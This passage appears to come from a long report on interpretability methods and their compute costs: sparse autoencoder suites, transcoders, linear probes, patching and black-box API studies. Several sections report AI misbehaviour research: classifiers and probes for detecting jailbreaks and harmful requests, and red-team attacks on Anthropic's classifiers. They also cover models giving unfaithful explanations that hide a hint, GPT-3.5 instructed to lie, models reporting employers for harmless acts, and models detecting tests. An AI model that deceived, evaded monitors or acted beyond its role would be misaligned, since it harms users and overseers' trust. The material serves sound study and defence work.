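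Even OpenAI could not train its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, until it stopped improving. Gao and colleagues attribute this to limited compute. They found that the number of tokens an SAE for GPT-4 needs to reach that point grows with about the 0.65th power of its width. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the largest SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same accuracy, so interpreting them this way takes more compute.

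OpenAI released its code, SAEs for the small open model GPT-2, and an online viewer for the GPT-4 directions. Outsiders could browse those directions, but whatever their budget, they could not train their own SAE on GPT-4.

### Covering whole models

An SAE for one layer shows which concepts are present there but not how earlier layers produced them. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope in 2024 to make it possible to trace concepts across layers. They trained SAEs of two sizes at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The smaller size has about 16,000 directions, and the larger has about 65,000 for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. They also trained SAEs with about a million directions for three layers of each model, and a few SAEs for the chat version of the 9B model. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately.

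Lieberum and colleagues say they used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, and the SAEs they list account for most of it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which by the same formula took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Applying the formula to every SAE in the release gives about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP for one sparsity level. With five levels each, roughly the average, the total is 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 19% of GPT-3's training compute. Test runs and failed runs could easily account for the rest.

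Nearly half of this total comes from the 131,000-direction SAEs at the 126 places in the 9B model. The million-direction SAEs account for another 30%, although they cover only six layers altogether. Running the Gemma models to produce the activations adds less than 2%, if DeepMind ran each model over the text once. For a single SAE, by contrast, that step took more compute than the training did.

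On rented chips with the speed and price assumed earlier, 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP would take about 41,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $80,000. Slower software, tuning and failed runs could multiply that several times, but the cost of computation alone would not have kept a well-funded university from building Gemma Scope. Storing 20 PiB of activations at $20 per terabyte would cost about $450,000 a month. The storage, the data servers that kept the chips busy and the engineers to run it all were probably harder to find outside a large company. Lieberum and colleagues say that the high cost of such suites limits research outside industry.

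Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, despite having reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) earlier that year. The release covers the five Gemma 3 models, which have 188 layers in total. At three places in every layer, it provides SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 directions, each at two sparsity levels. That makes 2,256 SAEs, not counting the transcoders, the extra widths at four depths in each model, or the second version of everything for the chat models.

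DeepMind made the chat versions by taking each SAE for the base model (the version before chat training) and training it a little further. Earlier experiments had shown that most directions survive chat training, so each SAE needed little extra training. Starting from the base model's SAEs also makes the two versions easier to compare, because most directions in one have a counterpart in the other.

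Two more collections appeared in 2026, both from Alibaba. Its Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026) in May, with SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The team saved effort by covering only the residual stream and offering at most two SAEs per layer, 544 in total. It also used the SAEs in its own development work. In one example, a model answered an English prompt with stray Chinese text, and the team fixed this by suppressing a single direction for Chinese.

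Working for a large company evidently doesn't guarantee a large interpretability budget. A smaller group at Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology trained SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 on 14 NVIDIA H20 chips (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). They covered three places in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream in the first nine of the 8B model's 36 layers. Cost was presumably the reason, since they describe training a full suite for a large model as "highly resource-intensive".

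Llama Scope, which researchers led from Fudan University released in 2024, is an important exception. According to He et al., it covers each layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B. An academic group with enough hardware could therefore build a full suite for a mid-sized model in the same year as DeepMind, but the suites for models of 27 billion parameters or more came from companies.

| Suite | Models | Places covered | Directions per SAE |
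|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, a little of 27B | Three in every layer of 2B and 9B | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Three in every layer, plus transcoders | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream in every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | Three in every layer of 1.7B and 4B | 16,000 and 65,000 (1.7B model) |

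### Dictionaries that span several layers

Researchers who want to trace a computation often use transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward block, instead of SAEs. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, they can calculate the effect of one transcoder direction on another in a later layer with a simple multiplication. They can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which directions contributed to a prediction and by how much.

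*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that these graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes, partly because the same concept appears in many layers and each layer's transcoder learns it separately. Anthropic developed two kinds of dictionary that address this duplication. A crosscoder learns one shared set of directions for the activations of several layers. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, does the same for the computation of the feed-forward blocks. Each of its directions reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

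A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers that it connects. In a model with L layers, directions in the first layer need L decoders, those in the second need L − 1, and so on down to one for the last layer:

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) / 2

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a CLT for it needs 351 decoders, whereas ordinary transcoders would need 26. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of decoders.

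DeepMind trained CLTs only for its two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It also trained crosscoders for all five model sizes, but on only four layers of each model. Each direction in these crosscoders can write only to its own layer and later ones, so four layers need ten decoders. Sparse kernels based on OpenAI's made the amount of arithmetic grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The kernels didn't reduce the number of parameters, so DeepMind still had to spread the decoders over many chips.

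The team saved further time by building the multi-layer models from single-layer ones it had already trained. At first it joined the single-layer dictionaries together, but the result contained many near-copies of the same concept from different layers. It then went through the layers in order, and whenever it selected a direction, it excluded the most similar ones in later layers. Training began with many active directions per token and reduced the number over 50,000 steps. In a crosscoder built this way, the decoder directions still resembled their starting values at the end of training, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs had already learned much of what the crosscoder needed.

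Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need more compute than transcoders, but they make the graphs simpler. In a test prompt on Gemma 3 1B, DeepMind needed fewer CLT directions than transcoder directions to account for the same share of the influence on the model's answer.

Academic groups have only recently begun to train CLTs on models of this size. Draye and colleagues, who work mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto, point out that Anthropic has not released its training code. They wrote their own and used it to train a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 directions in each of the model's 16 layers. Each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million weights. If each layer has a decoder for its own output as well as for every later layer's, as in DeepMind's count, the CLT has 16 encoders and 136 decoders. Together they have 20 billion parameters,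 about 16 times as many as the model itself. Ordinary transcoders of the same width would have 4.3 billion.

Draye and colleagues divided the directions among eight H100 chips and trained on 300 million tokens in 17 hours. Their software switches to a sparse calculation once few enough directions are active, which happened well before the end of training. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $270. They still describe CLTs as expensive to train and analyse, and leave larger models for future work.

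Some projects reduce the number of layers instead. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of chess-playing transformers, trained a CLT on only two layers, which need three decoders, because it lacked the computing power to cover more. It used those two layers because early tests had found the most interpretable directions there.

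## Which methods do small budgets favour?

A group that can't afford to train dictionaries such as SAEs can still use several methods if it has the weights of a model it can run. Linear probes, steering vectors, the logit lens and patching need activations from only a few thousand short texts, or even a single prompt. Large companies use these methods too, and linear probes have beaten SAEs in several published comparisons.

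### Linear probes

A linear probe turns an activation vector x into the probability that a text has some property, such as being true:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in x, b is an offset, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it.

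Suppose a student wants to probe one layer of Gemma 2 9B with 10,000 labelled statements and keeps only the vector at the last token of each. These vectors take up:

10,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 143 MB

DeepMind's recording for one place in the same model was about 800,000 times as large. If the statements average 100 tokens, running the model over them takes about 46 seconds on the chip assumed earlier. The probe has only 3,585 parameters, so a laptop can train it quickly. Labelling the statements may well take longer than the computing, since a person who needed 20 seconds per statement would spend 56 hours on them.

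Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. The method spread through language research after Google released BERT in 2018, a transformer that anyone could download. Its standard version had about 110 million parameters, few enough to fit on one ordinary graphics card. Researchers trained probes to find out whether BERT's activations contained parts of speech, sentence structure or the person a pronoun refers to. By early 2020, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) could survey more than 150 studies of the model. It links the number of studies to two facts: nobody knew why BERT worked so well, and models of its size were hard to experiment with during training. Analysing the finished model took much less compute than training new versions of it. Hardly anyone outside Google could have taken part without the free download, though it can't have been the only reason for the boom.

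Probing soon attracted criticism, which Belinkov reviews in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). One objection is that the model may never use the information that a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the activations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could detect a property was unrelated to how much BERT depended on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 by a cruder method, removing the 96 of the model's 144 attention heads that mattered most for a property and measuring the damage to the model's predictions.

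A probe also needs labels, so someone must already have a property in mind. But the probe may learn something else that correlates with the label. If all the true statements in a dataset are short, a probe for truth may measure length.

### Steering vectors and the logit lens

A steering vector for flattery, for example, is the difference between two average activations:

v = mean(x for flattering replies) − mean(x for frank replies)

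Whatever the two sets of replies have in common cancels out. The strength of the steering depends on the multiple of v that researchers add to the residual stream:

x_new = x + αv

A positive α should make the replies more flattering and a negative α should make them franker, though a very large α tends to produce nonsense. With 200 texts of 50 tokens in each set, the averages for Gemma 2 9B take about a second to compute, and v fits in 14 kilobytes.

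A probe trained on the same texts also yields a direction, w, but it may be a poor one for steering. In a comment on a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind, a researcher recalled earlier experiments in which probe directions classified texts well but did not work for steering, while the difference of averages did well at both. A standard result in statistics may explain this. If the two sets of activations have the same spread, described by a matrix Σ, the direction that best separates them is Σ⁻¹v rather than v. A classifier therefore gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, even if the model uses those directions.

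The logit lens is cheaper still, since it needs no labels and no training. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 using GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released. The lens applies the model's unembedding matrix, W_U, to the residual stream after an earlier layer ℓ:

scores = W_U · norm(x_ℓ)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. For the Space Needle prompt, a researcher can read off the top-scoring words after each layer and see where "Seattle" becomes the top-scoring word. This takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. The results are less reliable in early layers, because training fitted W_U to the final layer's vectors, and earlier layers may represent the same content differently. The layer 3 vector may therefore contain information about the answer even if its top-scoring words are nonsense. A later variant, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for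 each layer to reduce this problem.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Probes and the logit lens show what the activations contain. To learn which of them affect the answer, researchers use activation patching, as in the Space Needle experiment described earlier. Instead of adding noise, they can also take a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, say the Colosseum, and save its activations. They then run the Space Needle prompt again with a single activation n replaced by its saved counterpart:

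effect(n) = L(run with n replaced) − L(normal run)

L can be any measure of the behaviour, such as the score for "Seattle" minus the score for "Rome". If replacing one attention head's output makes L fall sharply, that head matters for the answer.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 8 heads each. On a prompt of 100 tokens, that gives 26 × 8 × 100 = 20,800 sites, and testing them all takes 20,800 forward passes. A small group could afford this for one pair of prompts, since it would take about half a minute on a chip working at full speed. But a reliable result usually requires an average over many pairs, and researchers may want to test single neurons as well as heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Testing each with a full forward pass would take:

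2.7 × 10^9 × 2 × 70 × 10^9 × 1,024 ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Starting each run at the patched layer would save about half, which hardly helps.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with the gradient approximation described earlier:

estimated effect(n) = (n_other − n_normal) · ∂L/∂n

All 20,800 estimates together need one forward pass on each of the two prompts, to get the activations, and one backward pass, to get the gradient at every site. This takes about as much arithmetic as four forward passes. Exact patching of the highest-ranked sites then identifies any that look important but aren't. It can't recover important sites that the estimate ranked near the bottom, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found two common ways for a site to be ranked too low.

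Gradient estimates of a patch's effect can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose a head puts 99.9% of its attention on one earlier token. Small changes to that token's score barely change the percentage, so the gradient is almost zero. If the patch lowers the score by 9, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.9 percentage points, but the attention actually drops to about 11%. Calculating the new attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, fixes this error. Doing so for all heads and tokens takes less compute than two forward passes.

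The other problem is cancellation. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly offset each other. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1, which makes an important site look trivial. AtP* corrects for this by running the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the right layer removes the offsetting effect. In the Gemma example, this requires 26 extra backward passes, so AtP* still takes several hundred times less compute than exact patching.

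In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) consider such repairs incomplete. In their tests on several models, most of the error came from how the network responded downstream of the patched component. The curvature at the component was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response, and a correction based on the component's curvature made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the approximation, which measures how the gradient changes along the patch and takes one more backward pass per component to compute. The size of this term also shows which estimates to distrust, so researchers can correct only those. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that applies the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82%. Patching methods, too, now suit a range of compute budgets, from a rough survey of a whole model to an exact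 test of a few sites.

### Linear probes against SAEs at DeepMind

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had the resources to use almost any method when they compared SAEs with linear probes in March 2025. Most of them had worked on Gemma Scope. To find out whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, the team tried detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

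The study used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added four kinds of jailbreak to harmful prompts and made some alarming-looking prompts harmless, such as by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. A separate set of 3,850 examples came from different sources and used two kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of harmless but alarming-looking prompt that were absent from training.

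The linear probe was almost perfect on this new set, with an AUROC of 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that used a single SAE direction could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 directions fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe on the original Gemma Scope reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new set than one on the real activations.

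The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful directions would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a weighted sum of 3,584 numbers. The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. A direction for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

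DeepMind moved its effort away from basic SAE research after these results and similar ones elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, and also found that simple methods could match SAEs at spotting poor data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong simple method to compare them with, and then the advantage disappeared.

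However, the AUROC of 0.999 may make linear probes look better than they are. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. One probe classified 98.8% of prompts correctly on data like its training set, but only 7.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. It still recognised 90.6% of the harmless prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, so its main error was missing harmful prompts. Part of the contradiction may come from the measures. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold for calling a prompt harmful, and a threshold that suits one dataset can be far too high for another. The training data may also explain part of it, because Smith and colleagues used more varied prompts, including jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes. An AI company needs one threshold that works on all its traffic, so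 the lower figures are a serious warning.

### Probes in commercial products

Many AI companies want to check every conversation for dangerous requests, and probes let them do this without the expense of having a second language model read everything. A probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations the main model has already computed.

Hoagy Cunningham, lead author of one of the 2023 papers that popularised SAEs, later worked on such probes at Anthropic. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. A probe on the average activation of the whole prompt did worse than a separate classifier that needed only 0.6% of the main model's computing. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage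 disappears in the average. The team got better results by scoring every token, smoothing the scores and taking the highest:

smoothed_t = 0.5 × score_t + 0.5 × smoothed_(t−1)

This probe's performance fell between that of classifiers that need 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the main model. Some of the test prompts came from people who had attacked other classifiers, but nobody had yet tried to fool the probe itself.

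*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that has been subjected to such attacks. Its probe reads every layer at once. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 FLOP per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter language model. In the full system, the probe screens all conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

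Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that adds about 1% to computing costs, down from 23.7% for its predecessor. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system's probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

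DeepMind had a harder time with long prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts hid a short request among whole code repositories. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each method missed, along with false alarms on harmless long prompts. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily.

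| Method | Long attacks missed | Long false alarms | Attacks hidden in a story missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a text classifier | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
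| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but over a million tokens a short request can still have too little effect on the weighted average. The rolling version averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. It almost solved the problem without any long training prompts, which had made training 22 times as expensive. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The best results came from using Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the time. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. This work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. All the methods in the table still missed at least a fifth of the attacks hidden in stories.

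In November 2026, the AI company Reflection AI reported that a probe could do better than a large language model at this task. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a nonlinear probe with about 350,000 parameters, built for the company's Beam model, that carries a memory from token to token. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 reading the text. Running the probe on one extra graphics chip slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

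These probes take little compute to run, but building them takes a lot of data and labelling. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages. An automated attacker produced many of the conversations, and labelling each passage took several calls to a language model. DeepMind had real user traffic and labels from security experts. A student can train a linear probe in an afternoon, but probably not one that a company could rely on against determined attackers.

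### What a probe cannot look for

Many people who still defend SAEs accept the results on harmful requests but object that the task favoured probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labels for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this distinction to sort the evidence. SAEs have mostly done worse than other methods on tasks that begin with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text is about basketball players or steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge. (For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt also beat SAEs, and that needs no access to weights.) The successes that Peng and colleagues cite begin with an open question, such as which features of a headline predict clicks or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe can't answer these questions without a list of candidates to test, which an SAE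 provides.

They also explain the losses. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activations, and usually contains less, so a probe on the activations starts with an advantage whenever labels are available.

In response to DeepMind's post, Tom McGrath called unsupervised learning, which works without labels, "the only way to actually learn something new". Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, agreed that finding unknown concepts remained promising. But he replied that the original hope was for SAEs to also represent concepts cleanly and, ideally, break activations down completely. He considered the gap on harmful intent, an important task, to be evidence against that.

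Sam Marks doubted that the experiment tested those hopes. Even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly, he argued, probes on a few of their directions might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had considered that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model might represent a concept that only resembles what people mean by harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept would perform worse than a probe trained on human labels, even though it described the model more accurately.

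Marks also sees a use for SAEs when the concept is known but nobody has data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If nearly all the nurses in the data are women and nearly all the professors are men, labels for profession and gender are almost the same, and a probe can't separate them. With an SAE, a researcher can interpret the directions and switch off those related to gender. Marks and his co-authors did this in an earlier paper, though he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could instead collect better data.

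## What can be studied through an API alone?

Probes, steering vectors and patching need activations, which the providers of closed models do not return. Outsiders studying Claude or GPT-6 have to work with the model's text and whatever else the API gives them. OpenAI's API gave researchers more to work with in 2020 than it does now. At least one black-box method no longer works on the strongest closed models because their developers hide the reasoning it depends on.

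### What the APIs return

OpenAI's GPT-3 API, which opened in 2020, could return the probability of tokens the user chose, as Michaelov and colleagues point out. Researchers can use these probabilities to test how well a model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. In one example, a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. The model should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither word is its first choice. GPT-3 also came as a bare language model, without the filters, hidden instructions and search tools that surround many current products. Fewer people could use it, though, because OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021.

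Detailed output probabilities can reveal facts about a closed model's architecture, and providers have narrowed what they return. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities (the form in which APIs report probabilities), according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Users also can't set its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the loss of log probabilities to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers). Another user had been getting log probabilities from GPT-4o, but OpenAI will shut down the remaining text versions of that model on 14 January 2027.

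A researcher can still estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times. If the model gives a certain answer half the time, 1,000 replies will usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points. But an answer with a probability of one in a million probably won't appear in those replies, so repeated sampling is little help in comparing two very unlikely answers.

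Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns its hosted models' raw reasoning. According to *Thinking*, an Anthropic documentation page that covers Claude Fable 5.2, customers get only a summary written by a different model. On recent models they have to request even the summary, and they pay for the full reasoning either way. If they ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer instead, they may get a refusal. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning. OpenAI also provides summaries on request and reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning. Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI says some of its limits on reusing hidden reasoning are meant to prevent distillation, or training one model on another's output.

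Fine-tuning through an API lets outsiders train a behavior into a closed model and see what else changes. However, OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-5 will happen on 11 December 2026.

To repeat an experiment, a researcher needs the same version of the model. Anthropic treats each full model name as a fixed snapshot and releases updates under new names. OpenAI has also offered dated versions, but in October 2026 its developer reference page *Create chat completion* listed none for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. The latest one listed was for GPT-5.5.

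Some frontier models are not open to the public. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes two models with the same capabilities. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which runs with safety classifiers that can decline a request, but only approved customers can use Mythos. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved organisations.

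### Changing the prompt and asking further questions

The simplest black-box experiment changes one thing in a prompt and compares the answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* to test whether models explain their answers truthfully. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by a few worked examples, and the models reasoned step by step before answering. In one test, they altered the prompt so that the correct option in every example was (A). In another, the prompt suggested a particular answer.

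Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Instead, the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Since the question had not changed, the hint must have caused the drop, and the researchers could establish this without seeing any activations. They could not tell where in the network the hint had its effect, and they had to think of the hint before testing for it.

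This experiment has become harder to interpret on the latest closed models. If a hint is missing from a summary of Claude's reasoning, the model that wrote the summary may have left it out.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built a lie detector from text alone in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 factual questions and instructed it to lie in some of its answers. After each answer, they asked the model a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, most of them unrelated to the original question. They trained a classifier to predict from these replies whether the earlier answer was a lie. The classifier worked like the linear probe described earlier, but used the model's replies as input instead of its activations.

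The detector also worked on other models, including some that researchers had fine-tuned to lie, and on lies in a simulated sales conversation. Lying evidently affected how these models answered unrelated questions afterwards. A model that kept up a consistent act might evade detection. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models that predate hidden reasoning. OpenAI has also retired the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original experiment, so nobody outside the company can repeat it exactly.

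### Resampling a chain of thought

A reasoning model may write more than a hundred sentences before it answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked out which of them matter by rerunning the model from different points in its own text. For each sentence, the procedure is:

1. Cut off the chain of thought just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer, 100 times. It will often write something different in that place.
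2. Do the same from just after the sentence, so that every run contains it.
3. From the first set, keep only the runs in which the replacement has a different meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If p(a) is the share of runs that reach answer a without the sentence, and q(a) the share with it, then:

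importance = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over all answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right 50% of the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or about 0.51. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is zero.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter open reasoning model from DeepSeek. For each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step influenced the answer most, while those that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation influenced it less.

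By contrast, an older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, and by this measure the calculations matter most. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may produce the answer even when an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable. Resampling captures the plan's effect because it lets the model finish its reasoning in every run. Two white-box measures based on attention correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at about 0.2.

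Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove its content, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, therefore counts how many times researchers have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing. It also introduces a stricter measure of importance, which compares the original with runs in which the idea never appears.

The method takes about 14,400 runs per chain of thought, because the chains averaged 144 sentences and each sentence needs 100 runs. (The runs from just before one sentence also serve as the runs from just after the previous one.) The chains averaged 4,208 tokens, so if the continuations average half that length, the model generates about 30 million tokens per chain. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol, that would cost about $300.

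In practice, nobody outside OpenAI could run this analysis on the model's own reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues call the method black-box because it uses only text, but it requires reading the raw chain of thought and restarting the model partway through it. Anthropic's Fable models reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API discards hidden reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. The method still works on open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on that model's full reasoning, which OpenAI withholds for the models it hosts.

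### Automated investigators

A person can read only so many conversations, so Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to question another. A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as the target model finding evidence of fraud at the company where it works. An "auditor" model then sets up the scene, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Afterwards, a "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or flattery.

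In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the scenario made clear that the act was harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been following a familiar story pattern more than weighing the harm. It reached this tentative explanation by changing the scenario and observing how the models behaved.

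The scores need checking. Michaelov and colleagues note that every automatic way of scoring free text, including using a second model as judge, is unreliable to some degree. The target model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. With an API alone, an investigator can look for signs of this only in the answers, not in the activations.

### Open models as stand-ins

If a closed model does something puzzling, a researcher can look for an open-weight model that does the same and study it with any white-box method. For example, the researcher might find by patching that a few attention heads in the open model respond to a certain phrase, predict that removing the phrase will change the closed model's answer, and test the prediction through the API.

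This assumes that the two models behave alike for the same internal reason. A successful prediction supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because different computations can produce the same output. Bogdan and colleagues found an internal difference even between two closely related models. Their reasoning model had attention heads that focused on a few earlier sentences, seemingly more strongly than those in the base model, which had the same architecture but no training in reasoning.

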